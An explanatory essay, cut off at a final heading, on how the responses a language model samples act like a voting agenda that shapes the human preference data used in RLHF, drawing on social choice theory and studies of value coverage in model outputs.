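# How a language model's own sampling sets the agenda for the human preferences it is trained on

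## How comparisons of sampled responses become a model's behavior

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. People read two or more responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices and gives each response a score. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring text. Researchers first used the technique on simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI and others had applied it to text by 2022, and the release of ChatGPT late that year made it famous. RLHF is now one of several stages in making a chat model.

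A language model, often an earlier version of the one being trained, generates most of the responses that human raters compare. Raters who disagree do not get to discuss their differences, because the training procedure merges all their choices into one set of scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, analyze this merging using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into a collective decision. In the terms of that theory, raters are voters, responses are alternatives, and the responses a model happens to generate for a prompt make up the ballot.

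### From a prompt to a choice

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens at each step. For any one prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over all the texts it could give. Researchers call this distribution a policy and write it π. Running the same prompt twice usually gives two different texts. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draws are. At zero the software always picks the most likely token, and higher values increase the probability of drawing unlikely ones.

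A pretrained model only continues text, so developers first fine-tune it on example questions and answers (supervised fine-tuning). Then they draw a few responses to each prompt in a set. The sampling distribution μ gives the probability μ(y) that a draw yields response y. In the simplest setup, μ is the fine-tuned model's own policy. It can also be a mixture of several models at several temperatures, with some human-written texts included.

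A rater sees the candidate set, meaning the two or more responses drawn for a prompt, and marks the better one. In some interfaces, the rater also marks how much better it is. The result is a record that one response was preferred to another on that prompt. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the preferred response need not be correct. It only has to be better than the other candidates, and sometimes every candidate is wrong. P(y ≻ y′) denotes the share of the whole population of raters who prefer y to y′.

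### From choices to scores

The reward model has to turn these wins and losses into one number per response. The usual route is the Bradley-Terry model. Give every item a hidden strength p greater than zero, and suppose that item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). An item three times as strong as its opponent then wins three times out of four. Writing each strength as an exponential, p = exp(β·r), gives the form that reward models use:

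P(y ≻ y′) = σ(β·(r(y) − r(y′))), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

Here r(y) is the reward of response y, and β sets how steeply the chance of winning rises with the gap in reward. Most implementations leave β at 1. Equal rewards then give each response an even chance, a gap of one point gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of two points gives it 88%. The predictions depend only on these gaps, so adding ten points to every response's reward doesn't change them.

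In practice the reward model is usually itself a language model, with a final layer that puts out a single number in place of next-token probabilities. Training adjusts its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which comes to the same thing as minimizing

L(r) = − Σ log σ(β·(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)))

where y⁺ is the winner of a comparison, y⁻ the loser, and the sum runs over all recorded comparisons. If the reward model gave the observed winner a 90% chance, that comparison adds about 0.1 to the loss. If it gave the winner a 10% chance, the comparison adds 2.3. Each record pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, and it pushes harder the more surprising the result was.

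The sum covers only pairs that somebody compared. The reward model can score any text, but its scores for responses outside the data are extrapolated. Responses that μ produces often appear in more terms of the sum than rare ones, so the fitted rewards can depend on μ as well as on what raters think.

Halpern and colleagues observe that the standard interpretation of a Bradley-Terry fit also assumes that raters' conflicting choices are noisy measurements of one underlying quality. That is reasonable enough when raters disagree because one of them was tired. If they disagree because they want different things, there is no single quality to measure, but the fit still gives each response one score.

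### From scores to behavior

The last step trains the policy to earn high rewards without straying too far from where it started. Call the starting model the reference policy, π_ref. The objective is to choose π so as to maximize

E[r(y)] − λ·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the expectation is over responses drawn from π. The KL divergence is the average, again over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)); it is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they come apart. The number λ sets the price of that distance. (Letters vary between papers. Lambert writes β for λ, and Halpern and colleagues write β for 1/λ.)

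*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the policy's outputs similar to the text the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are somewhat reliable.

For a given prompt this problem has an exact solution:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/λ)

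Dividing the objective by −λ turns the problem into minimizing the average under π of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/λ. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives the average of log[π(y) / (π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/λ))]. The denominator does not sum to one over all responses, but dividing it by its total, Z, normalizes it and only shifts the expression by a constant. Apart from that constant, the expression is the KL divergence between π and the normalized denominator. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best π is the normalized denominator, π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/λ)/Z.

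Training reweights the reference policy. Each response starts with its probability in π_ref, which is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If two responses' rewards differ by one point, training multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward response by 2.7 when λ = 1 and by 148 when λ = 0.2. Halpern and colleagues conclude that when the penalty is weak, a seemingly negligible error in the reward model's scores can move a great deal of probability. This solution is the target of training, but real runs only approximate it because the policy is a neural network updated a finite number of times.

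Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives r(y) as λ·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a term that cancels in any comparison. DPO uses this expression in the Bradley-Terry loss to fit the policy directly to the recorded wins and losses.

One model can serve several roles in this process. Stiennon and colleagues used their supervised models to generate the first summaries for comparison and to initialize both the policy and the reward model. The KL penalty also measured distance from the supervised model. The mathematics does not require μ and π_ref to be related, but in that project they overlapped, so the text raters were likely to see was also the text the policy was likely to produce at the start of training.

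### Which models write the candidates

The early systems differ more than the standard three-step diagram suggests. Stiennon and colleagues showed raters two summaries of the same Reddit post. The summaries came from the current policy, the initial policy, baseline systems and the people who wrote the posts, and the published dataset holds 64,832 such comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into 6 to 36 pairs. Most responses came from supervised models, and some came from models already trained with reinforcement learning. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

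For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta went back to having raters compare two responses at a time. Raters wrote their own prompts and chose between responses from two variants of the model, sampled at varying temperatures to make them more diverse. Meta collected more than a million comparisons this way, in weekly batches. Before each new round of tuning, it gathered fresh comparisons of responses from the latest versions of the model, so the model being trained supplied the options for its own preference data. Meta said it did this because a reward model quickly loses accuracy on text unlike the text it learned from.

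Candidate sets are still usually small. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), they typically contain at most four responses, sampled independently from one or more models.

In recent practice, at least where developers publish their methods, the candidate responses are less closely tied to the model being trained. The best-documented recent human data come from NVIDIA. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes just over 40,000 samples, each with two responses to the same prompt from different models in a pool of 17. Three to five raters judged every sample. If even one rater marked both responses invalid, the team removed the sample, so the final data contain no cases in which a rater rejected both. The team also removed samples on which even the three most similar judgments differed widely, since it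 took this as a sign that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something.

The policy's own samples come in later, during reinforcement learning, when a model judges them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the report on one of NVIDIA's open models, describes a generative reward model, which is a language model that reads two candidate responses, reasons about their strengths in writing, and then scores each and ranks the pair. Its training data include HelpSteer3 and a set of votes from Arena, a public website where users compare anonymous models. What this kind of judge compares the policy's responses with varies by recipe. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), it compares all pairs of the policy's own responses to a prompt. For one of the models behind *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA instead compared every response with one fixed response from Gemma 4 31B-it, an open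 model from Google, so the policy supplied only one side of each comparison.

The Allen Institute for AI took another route in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), training its reasoning model in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The DPO stage built on delta learning, the idea that the gap in quality between the two responses matters more than which models they come from. According to Lambert, the preferred responses came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen 3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size. In such pairs, the choice of models determines which response is labeled as preferred, and nobody judges the responses themselves.

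Developers of the leading closed models have not made public how they get their candidate responses. Lambert reports that frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that outsiders do not know how they balance it against AI feedback. The claim that a model generates the responses compared to train it is therefore true of *Llama 2*, partly true of the NVIDIA recipes, and an educated guess for the strongest systems of 2026. In all the recent recipes above, though, some language model wrote nearly all the responses that were compared.

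### Three responses and a fixed set of opinions

A small example makes it possible to separate what raters think from what the ballot does. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and that raters hold these views:

| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | A | B | C |
| 35% | B | C | A |
| 10% | C | A | B |

In head-to-head comparisons, 65% of raters prefer A to B (the first and third groups), 55% prefer A to C (the first group alone), and 90% prefer B to C (the first two groups).

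In voting theory, an option like A that beats every other option in head-to-head majority votes is called a Condorcet winner. A Condorcet winner need not exist. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the table here, majorities of raters prefer A to both B and C, and B to C, so there is no cycle.

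Another way of choosing is the Borda count. With three options, each voter gives two points to a first choice, one to a second choice and none to a last choice, and the option with the most points wins. Averaged over the raters in the table, the scores are:

- A: 2 × 0.55 + 1 × 0.10 = 1.20
- B: 1 × 0.55 + 2 × 0.35 = 1.25
- C: 1 × 0.35 + 2 × 0.10 = 0.55

B narrowly wins the Borda count, even though 65% of raters prefer A to B. B beats C by a wide margin and few raters rank it last, whereas more than a third rank A last. An option's Borda score is the sum of its head-to-head shares (for A, 0.65 + 0.55), so the pairwise data that RLHF collects are enough to compute it.

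The same opinions do not fit the Bradley-Terry formula. With β = 1, a 65% win rate for A over B requires a reward gap of 0.62, and a 90% win rate for B over C requires a gap of 2.20. Gaps add up, so A should be 2.82 points above C, and 94% of raters should prefer it to C. Only 55% do. No three rewards reproduce all three results, so a reward model fitted to these raters must get at least one wrong, however much data it has.

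So reasonable procedures can already disagree about whether A or B is the best response, even when all three responses are considered and every rater's full ranking is known. A training run has much less information, because raters compare only the pairs the sampler happened to produce, in whatever proportions they came up. If the raters' opinions stay fixed, what can the choice of candidates still change?

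## What control of the agenda can do in voting theory, and how far a sampler resembles an agenda setter

Political scientists have long studied how much one person can get from a committee whose opinions are fixed by deciding what it votes on and in what order. Under some rules, that person can get nearly any outcome. Someone might call a sampler an agenda setter because of these results, so it matters what each of them assumes.

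### The order of the votes

Many committees choose among several options by successive elimination. Two options go to a majority vote, the winner meets the next option, and whatever survives the last vote is the decision. Suppose three voters have these rankings:

- Voter 1: X, then Y, then Z
- Voter 2: Y, then Z, then X
- Voter 3: Z, then X, then Y

Voters 1 and 3 prefer X to Y, voters 1 and 2 prefer Y to Z, and voters 2 and 3 prefer Z to X. Every option loses to one of the others, so there is no Condorcet winner, and the decision depends on which two meet first:

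| First vote | Winner then meets | Decision if voters are sincere | Decision if voters look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | Z | Z | Y |
| Y against Z | X | X | Z |
| Z against X | Y | Y | X |

When voters sincerely choose the option they prefer in each vote, the last option to enter always wins, so a chair who wants X only has to hold it back until the second vote. Voters who look ahead may vote differently. In the first row, voter 1 likes X best but can see that X would then lose to Z, so voter 1 votes for Y in the first round and gets their second choice instead of their last. The chair can still obtain any of the three options, but each requires a different order than it would with sincere voters.

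How much strategic voting protects a committee from its agenda setter depends on the agendas the rules allow. According to *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987), much of the theory held that a setter is close to a dictator when voters are sincere and far weaker when they are strategic. That conclusion came from studying only one type of agenda, the amendment agenda. When the article included all the types that common parliamentary practice allows, it found that the agenda had more influence, even with strategic voters.

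If there is a Condorcet winner, the chair can't change the outcome by changing the order of the votes. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, majorities prefer A to each of the others, so A wins no matter when it enters the voting. The chair can stop A only by keeping it off the agenda, in which case B beats C with 90% of the vote.

### Majority votes that lead anywhere

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that majority cycles can be widespread in a standard model of policy choice, contrary to the hope, described in *Agenda Manipulation*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, that they are rare or hardly affect votes. In this model, each policy is a point in a space of two or more dimensions, such as spending on schools and spending on roads. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever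 policy lies closer to it. An equilibrium is a policy that no other policy can beat in a majority vote. If there is no equilibrium, every point in the space belongs to one cycle, as *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting* summarizes the theorem, so some chain of majority votes leads from any policy to any other.

Three voters are enough to show this. Their ideal points are (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), and the starting policy is a compromise at (3, 3). The table gives each voter's distance from the policy, so smaller numbers are better.

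| Policy | Voter 1 at (0, 0) | Voter 2 at (10, 0) | Voter 3 at (0, 10) | Who prefers it to the policy in the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 4.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 | (start) |
| (6, 6) | 8.5 | 7.2 | 7.2 | Voters 2 and 3 |
| (6, −5) | 7.8 | 6.4 | 16.2 | Voters 1 and 2 |
| (−5, −5) | 7.1 | 15.8 | 15.8 | Voters 1 and 3 |
| (14, 14) | 19.8 | 14.6 | 14.6 | Voters 2 and 3 |

Each proposal passes by two votes to one, but after four votes the committee has a policy that all three members like less than the one they started with.

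At each step, the agenda setter picks two voters and reflects the current policy across the line through their ideal points. The reflected policy is as far from each of them as the old one was, so moving it slightly toward them wins both their votes, however much the third voter loses. Because the three lines do not meet in a single point, repeating the reflections carries the policy farther and farther out.

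In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) extended the result from voters with circular preferences around an ideal point to voters with any continuous utility functions, as long as no two voters' preferences coincide locally. Under those conditions, McKelvey concludes, an agenda of two-way votes can reach virtually any point, including points that are worse for every voter than some other point.

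The responses a model could give to a prompt differ in length, tone, caution and many other ways, so the many-dimensional case seems relevant. But the theorem only shows that a path exists. To follow it, a setter has to know the voters' preferences, be free to propose any point, and face voters who don't look ahead. The setter also has to decide when the voting stops, because anyone allowed to propose (3, 3) again after the vote reaches (14, 14) would win unanimously.

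### One proposal and a fallback

An agenda setter who can hold only one vote can still do well. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a local referendum on public spending. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending falls to a level set by law. The official wants as much spending as possible and knows the voters' preferences.

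Suppose spending runs on a scale from 0 to 100, the median voter's ideal is 50, and the fallback is 20. Each voter dislikes overspending and underspending equally. The median voter then finds 80 as bad as 20, since each is 30 away from 50, and everyone whose ideal is above 50 prefers 80 to 20. If ties count as votes in favor, as they do in Romer and Rosenthal, a budget of 80 passes and one of 81 fails. An open contest between rival proposals would have settled at 50.

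In general, a median voter at m and a fallback at q below m let the setter obtain 2m − q. A fallback of 40 yields a budget of 60, and a fallback of 0 yields 100. So the less voters get when they refuse, the more they end up approving. If the fallback is already at or above 50, no larger budget can win a majority and the setter gains nothing. (Without the symmetry assumption the pattern survives, but the decisive voter may not be the median one.)

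Romer and Rosenthal conclude from this that most voters may be better off if the official can raise some taxes without asking them, because that raises the fallback and weakens the threat. Oregon offered a possible test, because its law set each school district's fallback using a figure related to the district's 1916 spending, raised by 6% a year. The model predicts that, other things being equal, districts with a low base in 1916 spend more today. If competition between proposals determined budgets, the old base should make no difference.

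The model leaves out much, including turnout, repeated votes and voters who form coalitions. The setter in the model also cannot control the fallback.

### Setting an agenda for real people

Plott and Levine came to the subject as members of a large flying club that was about to decide which aircraft to buy for its fleet. They had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. Earlier discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly about those, and the club was going to decide by majority vote in one meeting. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, Plott and Levine (1978) concluded from their research that controlling only the agenda can, within a range of circumstances, be enough to control a group's decision. They acknowledged that nobody yet knew the limits of that range or exactly which principles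 explained the influence.

In later experiments, reported in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, Plott and Merlob gave a designer control over subcommittees, chairpersons and voting rules. The designer could steer group decisions toward a preferred outcome, and the participants thought the procedure was fair. This is a reason not to rely on raters to notice how the choice of responses they are shown affects the result. A rater comparing two responses has even less to go on than a committee member, because the rater can't see what else the model might have written.

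### Options that enter, leave or never come up

An agenda can be changed by adding or removing candidates as well as by reordering them. In *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001) asked whether any voting procedure could prevent losing candidates from changing the outcome by entering or dropping out. Their example is the cycle of X, Y and Z above. If X meets Y first and voters look ahead, Y wins. If Z withdraws, X beats Y in the only remaining vote. If Z ranks the candidates as voter 3 does, Z prefers X to Y and so has a reason to withdraw.

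Dutta and colleagues call a voting procedure candidate stable if no losing candidate can change the winner by withdrawing from the full field. They also require unanimity, meaning that a candidate whom every voter ranks first must win. They prove that with three or more candidates and no restriction on preferences, only a dictatorship, in which one voter's favorite always wins, satisfies both conditions. So under every other unanimous procedure, voters could have preferences for which a losing candidate's withdrawal changes the winner.

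Responses do not choose whether to run, so their candidacy is not strategic. But the definition of candidate stability does not depend on motives, so the theorem's core still applies to any rule that picks one winner. In the earlier Borda count example, A beats B by 65 to 35 without C, but B narrowly beats A when C is included, even though C comes last. Conditions that forbid this kind of influence are called independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Strategic Voting and Nomination* simulated eight voting rules and found Borda the most vulnerable to candidates who enter but cannot win.

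The theorem applies to procedures that pick one winner, so as stated it does not cover a reward model, which scores every response. Eraslan and McLennan, in *Strategic candidacy for multivalued voting procedures*, extended the framework to voters who are indifferent between candidates and to procedures that can return several winners. Those procedures are closer to a reward model, but they still do not score every candidate.

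Some options never reach a vote. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, criticized studies of local politics that looked for power only where people were visibly making decisions. Those studies missed what they called nondecision-making, the practice of "limiting the scope of actual decision-making to 'safe' issues". A group can do this by influencing a community's values, myths or political procedures, and the minutes of council meetings would not record it.

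Like the minutes of a meeting, a preference dataset records how raters decided between the responses they were shown, with no sign of the responses that no model produced. Developers sometimes narrow the dataset further after raters have voted, as Wang and colleagues did when they dropped the HelpSteer3 samples on which raters disagreed widely. There are good statistical reasons for doing this, but it also keeps the most contested comparisons out of training, which resembles nondecision-making more closely than random sampling does.

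### From a ballot to a sample

The voting results above concern a choice from known options. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) compared that situation with preference training and found differences at every stage. An election has a fixed, finite list of candidates, and the theory often assumes that each voter ranks all of them. In preference training, raters see only samples from a practically endless space of texts. Each rater judges a few of these samples, and few raters judge any one text. The raters may not represent the wider population, and nothing controls which raters judge which texts.

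Another difference is that an election produces a winner or a short list of winners, while preference training has to produce a function that scores any response, including those nobody has seen. An election that did the same would have to rate people who had not yet become candidates. Because a single reward function has to cover all prompts, Dai and Fleisig treat a prompt and its response together as one alternative.

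Leaving a response out of the comparisons shown to raters is less final than leaving a budget off the ballot in Romer and Rosenthal's model, where a budget that the official does not propose cannot pass. The reward model can still give a high score to a response that no rater saw, if it has learned from other prompts to score similar content highly, and training can then make that response more common. But the reward model learned from comparisons of responses that the sampler supplied, so the sampler also influences the scores of responses that raters never saw.

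Dai and Fleisig also ask which standard requirements on voting rules make sense in this setting. They translate unanimity and the requirement to choose a Condorcet winner into conditions on scores. They see no clear equivalent for the requirement that a majority's first choice must win, since the aim is no longer to find a single winner. They consider strategic voting less of a worry when there are so many alternatives.

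Their version of the Condorcet condition replaces majority preference with average preference. They represent each response as a list of features and each rater as a list of weights on those features, then compare two responses by the average difference in raters' weighted scores. If 60% of raters prefer one response by one point and 40% prefer the other by two, the average favors the minority's choice by 0.2 points. These averages also cannot form the cycles that McKelvey's chain of votes needs, because each response has one average score and the scores can be ranked. Any method that assigns a single score to each response removes cycles from its output, even if the raters' majority preferences contain them.

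### Pooled comparisons have no order

In successive elimination, an option that loses a vote is left out of later votes. The loss for a Bradley-Terry model is a sum over all recorded comparisons, so their order doesn't affect which rewards fit best, and the chair's tactic of saving an option for last has no direct equivalent. Order can matter in a similar way when developers train in rounds and sample each round from the latest model, as Meta did for *Llama 2*, because earlier comparisons then influence which responses are compared later.

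Pooling still lets whoever chooses the pairs influence the fitted rewards. Suppose a large group of raters divides equally among the rankings XYZ, YZX and ZXY, so that two-thirds prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X. If the data contain all three pairs equally often, the fit gives the three responses equal rewards. If the data contain no comparisons of Z with X, the rewards differ. With β = 1, a two-thirds win rate corresponds to a reward gap of 0.69, so X's reward is 0.69 above Y's and 1.39 above Z's. The reward model then predicts that 80% of raters prefer X to Z, but only 33% do.

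Leaving out the comparisons of X with Y puts Y on top instead, and leaving out those of Y with Z puts Z on top. Whoever picks the pairs can obtain any of the three results, as the chair could, without any rater changing an opinion.

A sampler that draws each response independently has less control than an agenda setter. If X, Y and Z can all come up, then X and Z will sometimes come up together. Independent sampling can make that pair rare but cannot remove it and keep the other pairs. Choosing which responses to pair can remove it. The NVIDIA recipe compared every response with one fixed response from another company's model, so it never compared two of the policy's own responses.

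The chair, the budget official and the members of the flying club all chose the agenda to get an outcome they wanted. A random draw is not meant to help any particular response win, and it takes no account of what raters like. The outcome can depend on the agenda even when nobody controls it. If the three voters draw lots for the order of their votes, each option wins a third of the time, and the order drawn determines which one wins. Most of what the theorems prove about this dependence still holds when the agenda is random, but their conclusions about how far a clever setter could push the result do not.

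Random variation of this sort partly averages out over many prompts and draws, but collecting more data from the same sampler will not remove a consistent bias in what the model writes.

### Is the reference policy a status quo?

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the agenda setter's leverage comes from the outcome that takes effect if voters reject the proposal. The reference policy looks like the natural counterpart to that outcome, since the KL penalty discourages the trained model from moving away from it. If raters were indifferent between all responses, and the reward model learned this, training would leave the model at the reference policy.

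The reference policy resembles the fallback budget in a referendum only in part. Raters cannot choose it by rejecting both responses, because it is not one of their options. Training also blends the reference policy with the rewards, whereas a referendum results in one budget or the other. In Romer and Rosenthal's model the law determines the fallback, while a developer is free to choose the reference policy. The most important difference is that the setter in their model benefits from voters' fear of the fallback. Voters approve 80 because they know the alternative is 20, but raters do not know what the reference policy would do, and a bad one does not pressure them to approve a response.

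The other response in the pair is a closer counterpart to the fallback in a referendum. A mediocre answer wins when its opponent is worse, much as voters pass an oversized budget when the fallback is bad enough. Developers can arrange this deliberately. In the *Olmo 3* recipe, a far smaller model wrote the rejected responses. The Bradley-Terry formula gives some protection that a referendum lacks, because a win over a weak opponent counts for less than a win over a strong one. How well this works depends on whether the weak opponent's score is right and whether a single score can describe that opponent at all.

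### Who holds the power

A sampler is an agenda setter if the term just means whatever determines the options. But the term usually suggests someone with power over the result, and political theorists disagree about whether a random process can have power.

By Bachrach and Baratz's strict definition, a sampler cannot have power over raters. The definition requires that two parties want different things and that one gives way for fear of a penalty the other threatens. In their example, a sentry orders a man to halt or be shot. If the man stops because he is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries, the sentry has not exercised power over him. A sampler demands nothing of raters and cannot punish them. But by this standard, developers do not have power over raters through sampling either. The definition seems too narrow for this case, because sampling also affects everyone who later uses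 the model.

Hayward and Lukes (2008), in *Nobody to Shoot?*, debate the broader notion of power, and their disagreement applies well to the sampler. Lukes, a sociologist, holds that only agents have power, partly because the purpose of locating power includes assigning responsibility. He counts effects that an agent did not intend, and effects of failing to act, as part of the agent's power, as long as identifiable people or organizations could have made a difference by acting otherwise.

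On this view, developers hold the power over the ballot. They choose which models generate the candidate responses, at what temperature, how many responses a rater sees and which records to discard. Meta varied the temperature for *Llama 2* to get more diverse responses, so at least one developer knew that the setting matters. On Lukes's account, developers are still responsible for excluding a response unintentionally if they could have noticed and changed the settings. A developer can sample and read a thousand responses to a prompt, but it is harder to notice what is missing from all of them. The case for holding the developer responsible is weaker where no reasonable check would have revealed the omission.

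Hayward, a political scientist, thinks the search for a responsible agent leaves too much out. Hayward and Lukes discuss older American cities, where poor and racially oppressed residents lack access to decent housing. Landlords who discriminate and officials who ignore it cause some of this. Some of it is the unplanned result of the actions of many buyers, lenders and planners, none of whom could direct the outcome. Lukes would not call that second part power, but Hayward would analyze it as power because the constraints are social in origin, fall unequally on people and can be remedied.

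A sampling distribution has a similar history. It reflects text written by millions of people, example answers supplied by contractors, and often the output of other companies' models. HelpSteer3 drew on a pool of 17 models. NVIDIA chose the pool, but if all 17 models tend to answer some question in the same way, neither NVIDIA nor any other single firm chose that tendency. Under Hayward's approach, we can criticize the tendency without first finding someone to blame. We also need evidence that it disadvantages some people more than others, and a skewed sample alone doesn't show that.

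Much of this depends on why one is asking about power. Someone deciding whom to hold to account for a model's behavior has good reason to follow Lukes and look to the developer, who can readily change the sampler. But looking only at the developer misses a lot if the aim is to find out which preferences are missing from the data. Hayward and Lukes agree that people can share political responsibility for an outcome to which they all contributed, even if none of them is to blame for it. That idea fits a pool of models from many firms.

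## Responses the model rarely or never produces

Raters see only a few sampled responses for each prompt, so a response that the model can write can still be missing from the comparisons. How often that happens depends on how probable the response is and how many samples the developer takes.

### The chance of reaching a rater

Take a kind of response, such as condolences that mention faith, and let p be the total probability that the sampling distribution μ gives to texts of that kind. One draw misses the kind with probability 1 − p, and k independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of them belongs to the kind is therefore

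1 − (1 − p)^k

Raters can show whether they prefer a kind of response only when they compare it with a different kind. If the model produces that kind with probability p, a pair of independent samples contains exactly one such response with probability 2p(1 − p).

| Probability of the kind (p) | Chance that a set of four includes it | Expected pairs, out of 10,000, that contrast it with something else |
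|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 5,000 |
| 10% | 34% | 1,800 |
| 1% | 3.9% | 198 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 20 |
| One in a million | 0.0004% | 0.02 |

At 1%, a developer would need 299 draws for a single prompt to have a 95% chance of getting the kind even once.

A whole dataset provides more evidence about a rare kind of response than a single prompt does. If p is 1% for each of 10,000 prompts and each prompt has one pair, about 200 comparisons will include a response of that kind. That may be enough for the reward model to learn a general lesson, provided it applies what it learns from one prompt to others. With a million comparisons, as in *Llama 2*, about 20,000 would include such a response, or about two if p were one in a million.

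The formula 2p(1 − p) gives the same result when p is 99% as when it is 1%, so if a model almost always answers in one style, raters who like that style get as few chances to show it as raters who prefer another.

### Why a higher temperature helps so little

Raising the temperature is a limited remedy because it varies a response's wording more easily than the values it expresses. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Wording varies easily because a sentence usually has several continuations that are about equally likely and mean the same thing. Changing the values takes either a very unlikely token at the right moment or a run of mildly unlikely tokens that all shift the response toward the same values, and temperature does not coordinate them.

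Suppose that at some point in a reply to a grieving user, a secular continuation has a probability of 98.9% and a religious one 1%, with the last 0.1% spread evenly over 100,000 tokens that make no sense there. At a temperature of 1.5, the religious continuation rises to 3.1%, but the nonsense tokens together rise to 31%. The same thing happens at every later token, so raising the temperature makes the text incoherent long before it makes religious replies common.

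Developers often prevent this by excluding unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps only the most probable tokens, stopping once their combined probability reaches a set threshold. A threshold of 0.9 would remove both the nonsense tokens and the religious continuation in the example. If this is the only place where the reply could turn religious, such replies are outside the support of μ, which means they can never be sampled.

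Zhang and colleagues found no steady relationship between temperature and the range of values in a model's responses. They tested temperatures only up to one, but the example suggests why higher temperatures would cause problems of their own.

### What people chose and what 21 models wrote

That finding comes from the study behind Community Alignment, a preference dataset that Meta released. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how much people's preferences differ and whether models' responses differ as much.

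They used two dimensions that the social scientists Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which prioritize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize individual autonomy and tolerance.

The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India). Each of the 15,000 participants saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help in talking to one's mother, and chose among four short responses. Two came from opposite ends of one of two value dimensions, one was balanced, and one was the default response of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Preferences varied widely within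 each country but little between countries. Most participants' choices averaged near the balanced point, but a substantial share fell clearly in each of the four quadrants that the two dimensions form.

Zhang and colleagues then had 21 models answer the same prompts 20 times each at a temperature of one, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced response. In English, nearly all the models' average scores were in the secular-rational and self-expression quadrant. The average preference of 59% of people was more traditional, or more oriented to survival, than any model's average. The models varied somewhat more in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved toward traditional and survival values.

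A model whose responses are secular on average could still occasionally write a traditional one, so the study also examined the sets of responses a rater would see. Averaged over the models, a set of four ordinary draws included at least one traditional response 15% of the time and at least one survival-oriented response 30% of the time. If every model and prompt had the same probability p per draw, those figures would correspond to a p of about 4% and 8.5%. The 15% figure would also be possible if traditional responses were common for a few prompts and never appeared for the rest. Drawing more responses would help only in the first case.

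As an alternative, Zhang and colleagues used negatively correlated sampling. They asked a model to write four responses at once that represent diverse values, but didn't specify which values. The model can take its earlier responses into account when writing the later ones. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values.

One prompt came from a user who was procrastinating and wanted to chat. Four responses sampled separately from GPT-4o all began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When GPT-4o wrote four responses together, one warned that chatting might be another way to delay, and another said that life isn't all about productivity. So the model could write both kinds of response, but ordinary sampling rarely produced them.

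The 41% figure should be read with caution because the main analysis excludes every case in which a participant chose the default Llama response. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually counted as secular-rational or self-expressive, which gave that side two of the four options. When they included the default choices, preferences shifted toward self-expression, though many people in each country still leaned toward survival values and the split between traditional and secular-rational values stayed balanced. Random choice would have selected the default 25% of the time, so it was popular even alongside alternatives. The responses missing from ordinary candidate sets are often ones that a minority wants.

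The survey also limited the responses participants could choose from. Llama wrote the alternatives as well as the default, and the researchers selected them. An earlier exploratory study, with about 200 people per country, let participants write the response they would have liked, and it helped the team choose which dimensions to use.

### Training on different candidate sets

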